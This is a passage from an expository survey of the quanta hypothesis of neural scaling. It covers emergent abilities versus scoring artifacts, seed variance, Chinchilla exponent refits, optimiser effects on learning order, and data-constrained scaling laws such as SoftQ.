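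These thresholds don't carry over to models trained on different text. Du and colleagues point out that the loss depends on the training text and the tokeniser, so a loss of 2.2 in one project may correspond to a different level of ability in another. Under the quanta hypothesis, a model trained mostly on code would also learn skills in a different order from one trained mostly on novels, because the skills' use frequencies would differ.

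### Jumps that come from the scoring

All-or-nothing scoring can also create apparent jumps between model sizes, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023. If an answer has ten tokens, errors on different tokens are independent and the model's probabilities match its accuracy, the score lags far behind the loss:

| Accuracy on each token | Loss per token | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.1% |
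| 0.9 | 0.15 bits | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.014 bits | 90% |

The loss improves mostly between the first two rows, but the score improves mostly between the last two. Someone who looked only at the score would miss much of the early progress.

Scoring of this kind delays the visible improvement, but whether it also makes it sudden depends on how fast the loss falls. Suppose the loss per token in nats is c·N^-a, with no floor, and the answer has m tokens. The probability of getting the whole answer right is then

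exp(−m·c·N^-a)

For the score to rise from 10 to 90 percent, N^-a has to shrink 22-fold, so the number of parameters has to grow by a factor of 22^(1/a), regardless of the answer's length. For longer answers, the score starts to rise at a larger model size, but the rise is no steeper on a logarithmic axis.

If a were 0.076, the exponent Kaplan and colleagues found for the mean loss, the rise from 10 to 90 percent would take more than a 10^17-fold increase in size. For the rise to happen within a tenfold increase, a must be about 1.3. The loss on these answers must therefore fall far faster than the average loss on text, and the scoring cannot explain why. A quantum at the right place on the list is one possible reason, though a narrow skill might also improve quickly without a sudden step.

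A strict pass mark can produce a sharper jump. Models often answer with their most probable token, so an answer can switch from wrong to right when the correct token's probability rises from 49 to 51 percent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score equal to a·log(s) + b rises steadily with scale s, but the result of a test that only records whether the score exceeds a threshold jumps from 0 to 1. But for a whole benchmark to jump this way, most of its questions have to cross the threshold at about the same model size.

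### Learning the format before the answers

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of long answers because the model only has to produce one letter. On MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option, which varies continuously. This probability still stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold, and then rose.

They also tried the Brier score, one of the continuous measures that Schaeffer and colleagues used. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. This score improved before the threshold, but a model can improve its score without being able to answer any of the questions. If a model always puts all its probability on option A, and the correct answers are evenly spread over four options, its average score is 1.5. If it gives every option 25 percent,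 its score is 0.75, the best possible without using the question. The models did no better than 0.75 until their loss reached the threshold.

Cross-entropy can mislead in the same way. Suppose a small model gives each of the four letters a probability of 1 percent, because it hasn't learned that the answer should be a letter. A larger model gives each letter 24 percent. Its loss on the correct letter is 2.1 bits instead of 6.6, although it is no better at telling which letter is correct. For the loss to fall below 2 bits, the model has to give the correct letter more than 25 percent, so it must start to distinguish correct letters from incorrect ones. A smooth loss curve can therefore combine two separate changes, one in learning to answer with a letter and one in learning which letter is correct.

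The reply shows that some apparent thresholds remain under continuous scoring. But on these benchmarks they consist of a flat stretch followed by a gradual climb, which is only part of an abrupt transition. A smooth benchmark curve would not refute abrupt learning either, because it averages over many questions.

### Lucky and unlucky runs

Plots of emergence usually show one training run at each model size. To see how much the results depend on chance, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that did not. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the average score rose more smoothly because the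 share of successful runs increased gradually.

Suppose the probability of success is 10, 30, 60 and 90 percent at four successive sizes. The average over many seeds rises steadily. A researcher who trains only one model at each size has a 71 percent chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success, but the jump may appear between any two successive sizes. About a quarter of the time, a larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded.

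The runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues scored them by the highest loss on any token in the answer, which changes continuously, instead of by exact matching. The two groups therefore did not come from the scoring, which supports the idea of skills that a network either has or lacks.

Successful runs first appeared abruptly when the networks had three layers or, in a separate series, two attention heads per layer, but most runs at those sizes still failed. The minimum capacity needed for success was well below the size at which a typical run succeeded, and between the two, success depended on chance. These results therefore do not support a definite size at which each skill appears, and a single run per size could greatly overestimate how large a network has to be.

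Training language models from scratch hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues used two already trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, the 80 runs of the smaller model split into two groups, one with accuracy near zero and one with at least 25 percent, the accuracy expected from guessing. The larger model consistently reached that level. The loss on the correct answers also split into groups, but the loss on the training text did not.

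The runs near zero had failed to give answers in the required form, so this experiment is better evidence about format than about knowledge. All the runs also started with the same trained weights in most of the network, so fully independent runs might behave differently.

In another experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples of questions fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure and one on word order. On test sentences where only the structural rule gave the right answer, networks with three layers scored around 70 percent. With six layers, most runs scored 100 percent and some scored 0. The runs that scored 0 had consistently learned the word-order rule, so they weren't simply missing a skill. A single list of quanta can't represent this choice between two mutually exclusive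 rules.

### Sudden learning in the Pythia runs

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for similar variation in ordinary pretraining, using the ten PolyPythias runs at each model size. One task was to continue a sequence that had already appeared in the prompt. Every run at 160 million and 410 million parameters learned it, but some runs of smaller models never did. The learning time varied from seed to seed, and larger models learned the task earlier on average. In the run they plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for a long time and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints.

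Baherwani and colleagues also traced the jump mostly to a change in attention patterns. When they copied the patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the model from the checkpoint before it, they recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model therefore already had nearly everything else the improvement required.

These results are better evidence of sudden learning than a jump between two model sizes, because they come from tracking single training runs. But the researchers studied only four short tasks, mostly with one prompt each, and all four depend on attending to the right earlier tokens. Induction heads were already known to produce sudden improvements in such tasks. The results don't show how much of language modelling is learned suddenly.

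In an artificial version of the problem, a one-layer transformer had to compute 16 output bits, each the parity of three input bits. The loss on each output bit dropped separately, in an order that differed from seed to seed. All the output bits were equally common and depended on the same number of input bits, so frequency and difficulty explain little of the order. Chance may also decide the order of neighbouring skills in language models, which would help explain why the order in which Liu and colleagues' models learned tasks was consistent for only about four pairs of tasks in five.

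When Baherwani and colleagues steered the attention heads towards the correct input bits, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately. The long plateaus therefore came from searching for the relevant inputs, not from the difficulty of computing parity.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Schaeffer and colleagues can explain why many jumps disappear when researchers change the score, but not why runs of the same size should form two groups on a continuous loss. Real emergence can explain the groups, but a jump between two single runs isn't enough to identify a size threshold. The two sides also disagree less than it sometimes seems. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some real discontinuities might exist. Zhao and colleagues note that 8 percent of the most jump-like datasets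 in the benchmark collection BIG-Bench still looked emergent in their analysis.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions* reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, jumped at the same time. The jumps occurred during training, so they do not establish whether abilities jump between model sizes.

Part of the disagreement is about which score matters. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that we have to consider what it means to master the task as well as the metric's mathematical form. A bank transfer with nine of ten account-number digits correct still goes to the wrong account, so an all-or-nothing score may describe the useful ability better, even if a smoother score is more informative about how the model learned it.

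*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a jump survives a change of metric, prompt or subset of the data, and whether a mechanism explains it. The jump on the repetition task in Pythia does well on two of these checks, because it appears in the probability of the correct token and the attention patterns explain much of it. Few of the benchmark jumps reported in 2022 have been examined as closely. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

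### Starting from the scaling law

Michaud and colleagues start with skills and derive the scaling law. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Arora and Goyal instead take the scaling law as given and work out what a falling loss implies about skills. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, a lower loss implies that a model gets better at single skills and at combinations of several skills, and that competence at both emerges at the same rate.

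This claim is surprising because a thousand skills can form about 41 billion different sets of four. A model could not learn each set separately from examples, and it does not have to if Arora and Goyal are right.

Arora and Goyal's argument doesn't require any skill to be all-or-nothing. It also can't explain why the loss follows a power law, because it assumes one. It doesn't predict which skills come first, either. The quanta hypothesis predicts an order based on frequency, so the fairly stable order that Liu and colleagues found fits it more directly. The delay before combined tasks emerged doesn't necessarily count against Arora and Goyal, because the 80 percent threshold would produce a delay even if the model improved on the components and the combination together.

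### Forecasting an ability from its frequency

If the quanta hypothesis is right, how often a skill is used should indicate roughly when models will acquire it. To make the forecast, we need a reference skill whose frequency and threshold we already know. A skill ten times rarer than the reference should need ten times as much data. Because a skill's rank is proportional to p^(-1/(1+alpha)), where p is its frequency of use, the rarer skill should also need about 5 times as many parameters at alpha = 0.4, and about 8 times as many at alpha = 0.083.

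For example, suppose models learn a skill that helps on one token in 100,000 once they have a billion parameters. A skill that helps on one token in a million should then appear at 5 to 8 billion parameters. Because the random seed matters so much, a sensible forecast would give a probability of success at each size instead of a single threshold.

Difficulty could make such a forecast wrong, because in the theory of Minniti and colleagues it affects learning time as much as frequency of use does. It is also hard to measure how often a model uses a skill. Counting the sums in a body of text would not show how often a model uses the skills behind addition, because some of those skills may also help with dates, prices or page numbers.

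No one appears to have published a forecast of this kind for a language model. Scaling laws predict a planned model's loss, so Du and colleagues' loss thresholds could help predict when it will reach a known ability, but only after someone has seen another model cross the threshold. Du and colleagues stress that performance while loss is above the threshold doesn't indicate the improvement to come, and that larger models may not have any new thresholds to cross.

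Liu and colleagues came closer to forecasting individual abilities. They predicted each combined task's learning curve from the curves of other tasks that the model represented internally in a similar way. The predictions accounted for 68 to 84 percent of the variation, depending on the model. However, the method needs the other tasks' curves from the same training run, and it derives a task's representation from prompts that the model answers correctly. It can therefore estimate the learning curve for an ability the model already has, but it cannot predict when a model will acquire an ability that no model has shown.

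Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Snell and colleagues in which some abilities emerged in smaller models after fine-tuning, or further training, on the task. They take this as a sign that the smaller models had enough capacity but had seen too few examples, as a theory based on use frequency would also suggest.

Researchers could test the frequency forecast with existing models. Liu and colleagues have published their tasks and data, and the training text of the Pythia models is public. Researchers could estimate how often each of the 53 simple skills would help with that text, use those estimates to predict the order of learning before looking at the curves, and check whether frequency predicts that order better than a ranking by difficulty.

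## Published scaling fits: do the exponents agree?

The relation between the scaling exponents is easier to test than a forecast based on use frequencies, because it needs only measurements of the mean loss. In the simple version of the quanta hypothesis, alpha_N equals alpha and alpha_D equals alpha/(1+alpha), so

alpha_D = alpha_N/(1+alpha_N)

When both exponents are small, the predicted difference between them is tiny. At an alpha_N of 0.08 it is only 0.006, too small for a realistic fit to detect. At 0.34 it is 0.086, so fits with large exponents are the most useful for testing the prediction.

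### The Chinchilla fit and its refit

The best-known fit with large exponents is the one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 for Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, give its values to more digits than the original paper did:

L(N, D) = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

If alpha_N is 0.339, the predicted alpha_D is 0.253. The fitted alpha_D is higher, at 0.285, but it is closer to this prediction than to 0.339, the value expected if the two exponents were equal.

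Besiroglu and colleagues then fitted the same formula to 240 of the original data points and got exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. The predicted exponent for data is now 0.26, but the fitted one is larger even than the exponent for parameters. Taken together, the new values differ from the old ones by far more than chance would explain. A, B and alpha_N do not differ significantly on their own, so the main changes are in the exponent for data and the loss floor.

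The floor and the data exponent are hard to estimate separately. Under the original formula, going from 10 to 100 billion tokens lowers the data term from 0.58 to 0.30 nats. If the floor were 0.1 nats higher, the data term would have to fall from 0.48 to 0.20, and its exponent over that range would be 0.38. Nobody can observe the floor directly, and an error of 0.1 nats in it is enough to change rough agreement with the quanta hypothesis into clear disagreement.

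The exponents also determine the best split of a computing budget between parameters (N) and data (D), which gives another comparison. Training compute is roughly proportional to N·D, and under the Chinchilla formula the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power alpha_D/(alpha_N + alpha_D). With the quanta relation, this power becomes 1/(2+alpha_N), which is always below one half. If alpha_N is 0.34, the power is 0.43, so with ten times the compute, it is best to use 2.7 times the parameters and 3.7 times the data.

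*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) estimates this power at about 0.50, using 115 data points recovered from a figure in the Chinchilla paper. The confidence interval is about 0.045 wide and excludes 0.43. The Chinchilla paper reported an interval only about 0.001 wide. The 2026 study could reproduce such a narrow interval by starting every resampled fit from the same finished solution, a common shortcut that makes the fits agree too closely.

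This is fairly strong evidence against the simple relation, but the interval reflects only the scatter of the data points. It would be too narrow if a sum of two power laws were the wrong formula.

### Scatter across studies

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues compared their prediction with exponents that Villalobos had compiled from earlier studies of several kinds of data. Most results from one study, by Rosenfeld and colleagues, had a smaller exponent for data than for parameters, as predicted. But the values varied widely, and some studies may have measured training steps instead of data. Michaud and colleagues concluded that the results were too messy to settle the question.

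More recent fits haven't settled the question either. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of network on the same text: an ordinary transformer, a network with only recurrent layers, and a hybrid with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Recurrent layers carry forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token, as attention layers do. Each kind of network came in seven sizes, from about 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with five amounts of data per size.

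| Fit | alpha_N | Measured exponent for data or steps | Quanta prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.071 |
| Pythia, by Michaud and colleagues | 0.083 | 0.037 to 0.06 (steps) | 0.077 |
| Chinchilla, original | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.253 |
| Chinchilla, refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Merrill and colleagues, transformer | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.201 |
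| Merrill and colleagues, hybrid | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.184 |
| Merrill and colleagues, recurrent | 0.183 | 0.227 | 0.155 |

The exponent for Merrill and colleagues' transformer comes closest to the prediction, but the confidence intervals for the three architectures are wide and largely overlap, so the data can't distinguish their exponents. All three fits account for at least 99.8 percent of the variation in loss, which shows that even an excellent fit can leave the exponents poorly determined.

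The measured exponent is above the prediction in six rows of the table and below it in one. If the simple relation is wrong, it more often underestimates how fast loss falls with data. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss without a floor, so their exponents are not directly comparable with the later ones.

### Skills that fall like dominoes

One possible reason is that the theory overestimates how long rare skills take to learn. It assumes that a skill's learning time is inversely proportional to how often the skill is used. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which Michaud co-authored, argues that this is true of plain gradient descent but not of the methods researchers normally use.

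In one experiment, a small network trained on two sparse parities, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer parity should have taken ten times as long to learn, but it took only about twice as long. The network began learning it rapidly just as it finished learning the common one.

The cause seems to be the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a rare skill with a weak gradient makes slow progress. The researchers used Adam, a common optimiser that rescales the steps. Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, moves every parameter by the same amount and uses only the sign of the gradient to set the direction. Suppose a common skill contributes 1 to a parameter's gradient and a rare skill contributes −0.1. The total is 0.9, so the parameter moves in the direction that helps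 the common skill. Once the network has learned the common skill, only the −0.1 remains, and the parameter moves by the same amount in the direction that helps the rare skill.

If every skill takes the same time once its turn comes, the number learned grows in proportion to the number of steps, S. The excess loss then falls as S^-alpha, so alpha_S equals alpha instead of alpha/(1+alpha). (Liu, Liu and colleagues write the skill frequencies as proportional to k^-alpha, so their alpha is 1+alpha here, and their formula alpha_S = alpha − 1 becomes alpha_S = alpha.) This makes the exponents for parameters and steps equal, which fits the refitted Chinchilla values of 0.35 and 0.37 much better. Liu, Liu and colleagues point this out but do not claim that the domino model fully describes scaling.

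Skills can be learned strictly one after another only if each is far more common than the next. Far down a power-law list, neighboring skills are almost equally common. At alpha = 0.35, the 1,000th skill is only about 0.1 percent more common than the 1,001st. In the paper's simulations, clean sequences appeared only when frequencies fell steeply, and only for the first few skills. The other learning curves were smoother.

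The exponent does not depend on the strict sequence, however. The paper also describes a resource model, in which all skills share a fixed total learning speed in proportion to the strength of their gradients. The total amount learned then grows steadily, whether the network learns the skills one at a time or many at once. Solving the model for power-law frequencies, with no speed lost to noise, gives the unlearned fraction of skill k after time t as

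exp(−c·p_k·t^(1+alpha))

At alpha = 0.4, the fall from 90 to 10 percent takes a ninefold increase in time. That is less than the 22-fold increase for simple exponential decay, but the fall is still gradual. Finding that alpha_S equals alpha is therefore no stronger evidence of sudden learning than the original exponent was.

In the resource model, some of the learning speed can also be wasted, for example when noise keeps disturbing skills the network has already learned. Once the gradients of the remaining skills are weak compared with this waste, the network again learns each skill at a rate proportional to its frequency, and alpha_S returns to alpha/(1+alpha). Higher learning rates and smaller batches increase the waste. The exponent for steps could therefore lie anywhere between the values given by the two formulas, depending on the training settings and the stage of training.

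### Is the theory still being tested?

At alpha = 0.35, that range is 0.26 to 0.35, which includes the original Chinchilla exponent for data and falls just short of the refitted one. If a theory is compatible with both values, neither is evidence for it.

Results on the parity task are similar. Liu, Liu and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiment with several settings of Adam. With the best-performing settings, the exponents tended to lie between the quanta and domino predictions, and no setting matched either relation exactly. This is evidence that the optimiser, which the 2023 theory left out, affects the exponents, but it isn't enough to predict the exponent of a new training run.

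Another model in the same paper represents each skill as a direction in parameter space, so the directions have to overlap when there are more skills than dimensions. With 1,000 skills and frequencies proportional to 1/k, this model gives an alpha_N of about 0.34, the same as Chinchilla's, while the quanta and domino models would both give zero. The match may well be a coincidence, since the number of skills was a choice made for the simulation. But if overlap does change alpha_N this much, we can't infer alpha from the parameter exponent either.

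Researchers could still test the domino explanation by stating the prediction in advance. They could train the same network on the same text with plain gradient descent and with sign descent, and check whether alpha_S rises from alpha/(1+alpha) towards alpha. On an artificial task, they could also make a rare skill twice as rare without changing its rank. Its learning time should double if skills are learned independently, and barely change if the domino explanation is right.

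The domino explanation also applies only to training steps. When a network trains repeatedly on a limited data set, a shortage of examples stops it from learning rare skills, and a better optimiser can't supply more. The exponent for unique data should therefore remain alpha/(1+alpha), even where the exponent for steps is higher. Chinchilla-style fits use only fresh text, so they can't separate the two exponents.

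### How parameters and data combine

So far, the comparison has taken the Chinchilla sum for granted, but the quanta hypothesis does not lead to a sum. If parameters and data limit the number of quanta independently, a network learns whichever number is smaller, and its loss is

L(N, D) = E + max(A/N^alpha, B/D^(alpha/(1+alpha)))

Under this law, only the scarcer resource matters, so two networks of different sizes would follow the same loss curve until the smaller one reached the limit set by its size. In practice, larger models reach a given loss in fewer steps. By the original Chinchilla formula, a model with 1 billion parameters needs about 25 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.5 nats, while a model with 10 billion parameters needs about 7 billion tokens. The smaller model has not reached its limit at that point, since the formula allows its loss to fall to 2.05.

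Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, consider a smoother law based on Michaud's 2026 account of the hypothesis. If n_N is the number of quanta the network has room for and n_D is the number the data can teach, the number learned, n, is given by 1/n = 1/n_N + 1/n_D. With U standing for the number of unique training tokens, this becomes

L(N, U) = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+alpha)))^alpha

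Under the formula, a network with room for 1,000 quanta and enough data for 1,000 would learn 500. The formula has the right limits when either resource is plentiful, but the quanta hypothesis doesn't determine how the two combine when both are limited.

The laws differ most clearly in how much a small network gains from extra data. Suppose more data raises n_D from 1,000 to 2,000. The table shows the resulting drop in loss at alpha = 0.4, as a share of the drop for an unlimited network:

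| Room in the network | Chinchilla sum | One outer exponent | Scarcer resource only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 quanta | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| 1,000 quanta | 100% | 59% | 0% |
| 10,000 quanta | 100% | 92% | 100% |

In the Chinchilla sum, extra data lowers the loss by the same amount at every network size. With the outer exponent, this benefit grows gradually as the network gets larger, while under the law based on the scarcer resource, it appears all at once.

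### Fits with limited data

Xu and colleagues measured this benefit directly. They trained transformers of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million unique tokens of web text. Training made up to 64 passes over the same text. For each of the 20 combinations of model size and token count, the researchers tuned the number of passes, the learning rate and the weight decay, which discourages large parameters and so limits memorisation.

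The gap in loss between the smaller data sets and the largest one widened as the models grew. This contradicts the Chinchilla law, which adds separate terms for model size and data set size, and fits a law in which the two interact.

They then proposed a law of their own, SoftQ, which adds a parameter ρ for the sharpness of the transition between the two limits:

L(N, U) = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+alpha)))^(alpha/ρ)

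Setting ρ to 1 gives the quanta law above. A very large ρ gives the law in which only the scarcer resource matters. Setting ρ to alpha gives a Chinchilla sum whose exponents obey the quanta relation.

The comparison also included a formula that Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2023 for repeated data. It keeps the sum but replaces parameters and tokens with effective amounts that level off as the model grows or the text repeats. Xu and colleagues fitted all four laws to their own 20 results and to an independent set from Kim and colleagues. They also fitted them to the three smaller data sizes alone and predicted the losses at 400 million tokens. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) errors in nats:

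| Law | Fitted parameters | All 20 results | Predicting 400 million tokens | Results of Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla sum | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta law | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The quanta law had the fewest parameters, but it roughly halved the error of the Chinchilla sum on the first two tests. SoftQ's error was even lower, about as large as the difference that random seeds can make. At 1.4 billion parameters and 100 million tokens, for example, one run's loss was 0.007 nats below the average of five runs.

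This is the best result for any formula derived from the quanta hypothesis, but it supports only the interaction between parameters and data, because an outer exponent does not require discrete skills. Kaplan and colleagues used a joint formula with an outer exponent in 2020 without assuming anything about skills. If that formula's two exponents obey the quanta relation, it is SoftQ with ρ = 1+alpha and no floor.

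The fits do not test the relation between the exponents either, because both the quanta law and SoftQ build it in. A fair test would let the two exponents vary separately and see whether the best values satisfy the relation. Twenty results over a fourfold range of data are probably too few for this. For an infinitely large model, the fitted SoftQ law reduces to

L(U) = 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125

with U in billions of tokens. A data exponent of 0.125 implies an alpha of 0.14, less than half the value from Chinchilla. The floor of 0.306 nats would mean that an ideal model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 74 percent, while the Chinchilla floor of 1.69 nats corresponds to 18 percent. The two studies used different text and tokenisers, but that is unlikely to explain such a gap. The fit evidently describes the measured range well without determining the floor, and so it can't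 determine alpha.

Predicting the results at 400 million tokens was also a modest extrapolation, since the fit included results at 300 million. And both data sets come from models trained repeatedly on the same text. On fresh text, the Chinchilla sum works well. Merrill and colleagues fitted it to models of up to about 1 billion parameters, and it predicted the losses of two models with 7 billion parameters to within 0.3 percent. If SoftQ describes how models learn skills in general, it should match or beat the sum on fresh text too. The Chinchilla data points that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted would be a good first test.

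### Board games

Neumann and Gros (2024) examined the hypothesis outside language in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learns board games by playing against itself. Neumann and Gros found that the frequencies of board positions follow a power law. It arises from the branching tree of possible moves, because many games share the same opening positions while most later positions are rare.

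The networks reduced their loss on common positions before rare ones, even though the common positions were harder to evaluate. This tests the claim that frequency determines the order of learning, because learning the easier positions first would have produced the opposite order. In language, common things are often also simple, so the effects of frequency and simplicity are difficult to separate.

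Some games showed inverse scaling, meaning that larger networks did not play better. These games also had unusual frequency curves, with endgame positions among the most common. The larger networks seemed to fit those positions better at the expense of more important ones earlier in the game, so lower loss on frequent positions evidently did not guarantee better play. However, this link between frequency curves and inverse scaling is a correlation, and a board position is not a skill. Gradual learning at a rate set by frequency would produce the same order of learning, so the experiment does not test whether skills are all-or-nothing.

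### More expressive architectures

Merrill and colleagues use the hypothesis to explain a result about architecture. They prove, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that their hybrid can solve problems that neither transformers nor the recurrent networks they use can solve alone. One such problem is tracking a series of updates to a program's variables and then using the result to look up a stored value. In experiments, the hybrid did this almost perfectly, while the other two got worse as the programs grew longer.

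It is not obvious why this ability should help with ordinary text, but a hybrid with 7 billion parameters needed 35 percent fewer training tokens than a comparable transformer to reach the same loss on web pages. Merrill and colleagues suggest that language modelling consists of many discrete tasks, and that a more expressive architecture can learn a larger share of them from the same data. In their theory, this lowers the coefficient B in the scaling formula but does not change the exponents.

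Their measurements partly agree with this. With all five parameters free, the coefficients were too uncertain to compare. When the researchers fixed both exponents at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. At that exponent, the transformer would need nearly 1.8 times as much data as the hybrid to reduce its data term to the same value. The differences in A and the floor were inconclusive.

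The study assumes the quanta hypothesis without testing it. Setting alpha_N and alpha_D equal conflicts with the simple version of the hypothesis, in which an alpha_N of 0.22 goes with an alpha_D of 0.18. In that version, skills that an architecture can never learn raise the loss floor, not B. A lower B would need another explanation, such as the hybrid learning each skill from fewer examples. A change in the constants alone would also fit Liu and Gore's theory, which has no discrete skills. Merrill and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis for future work to test.
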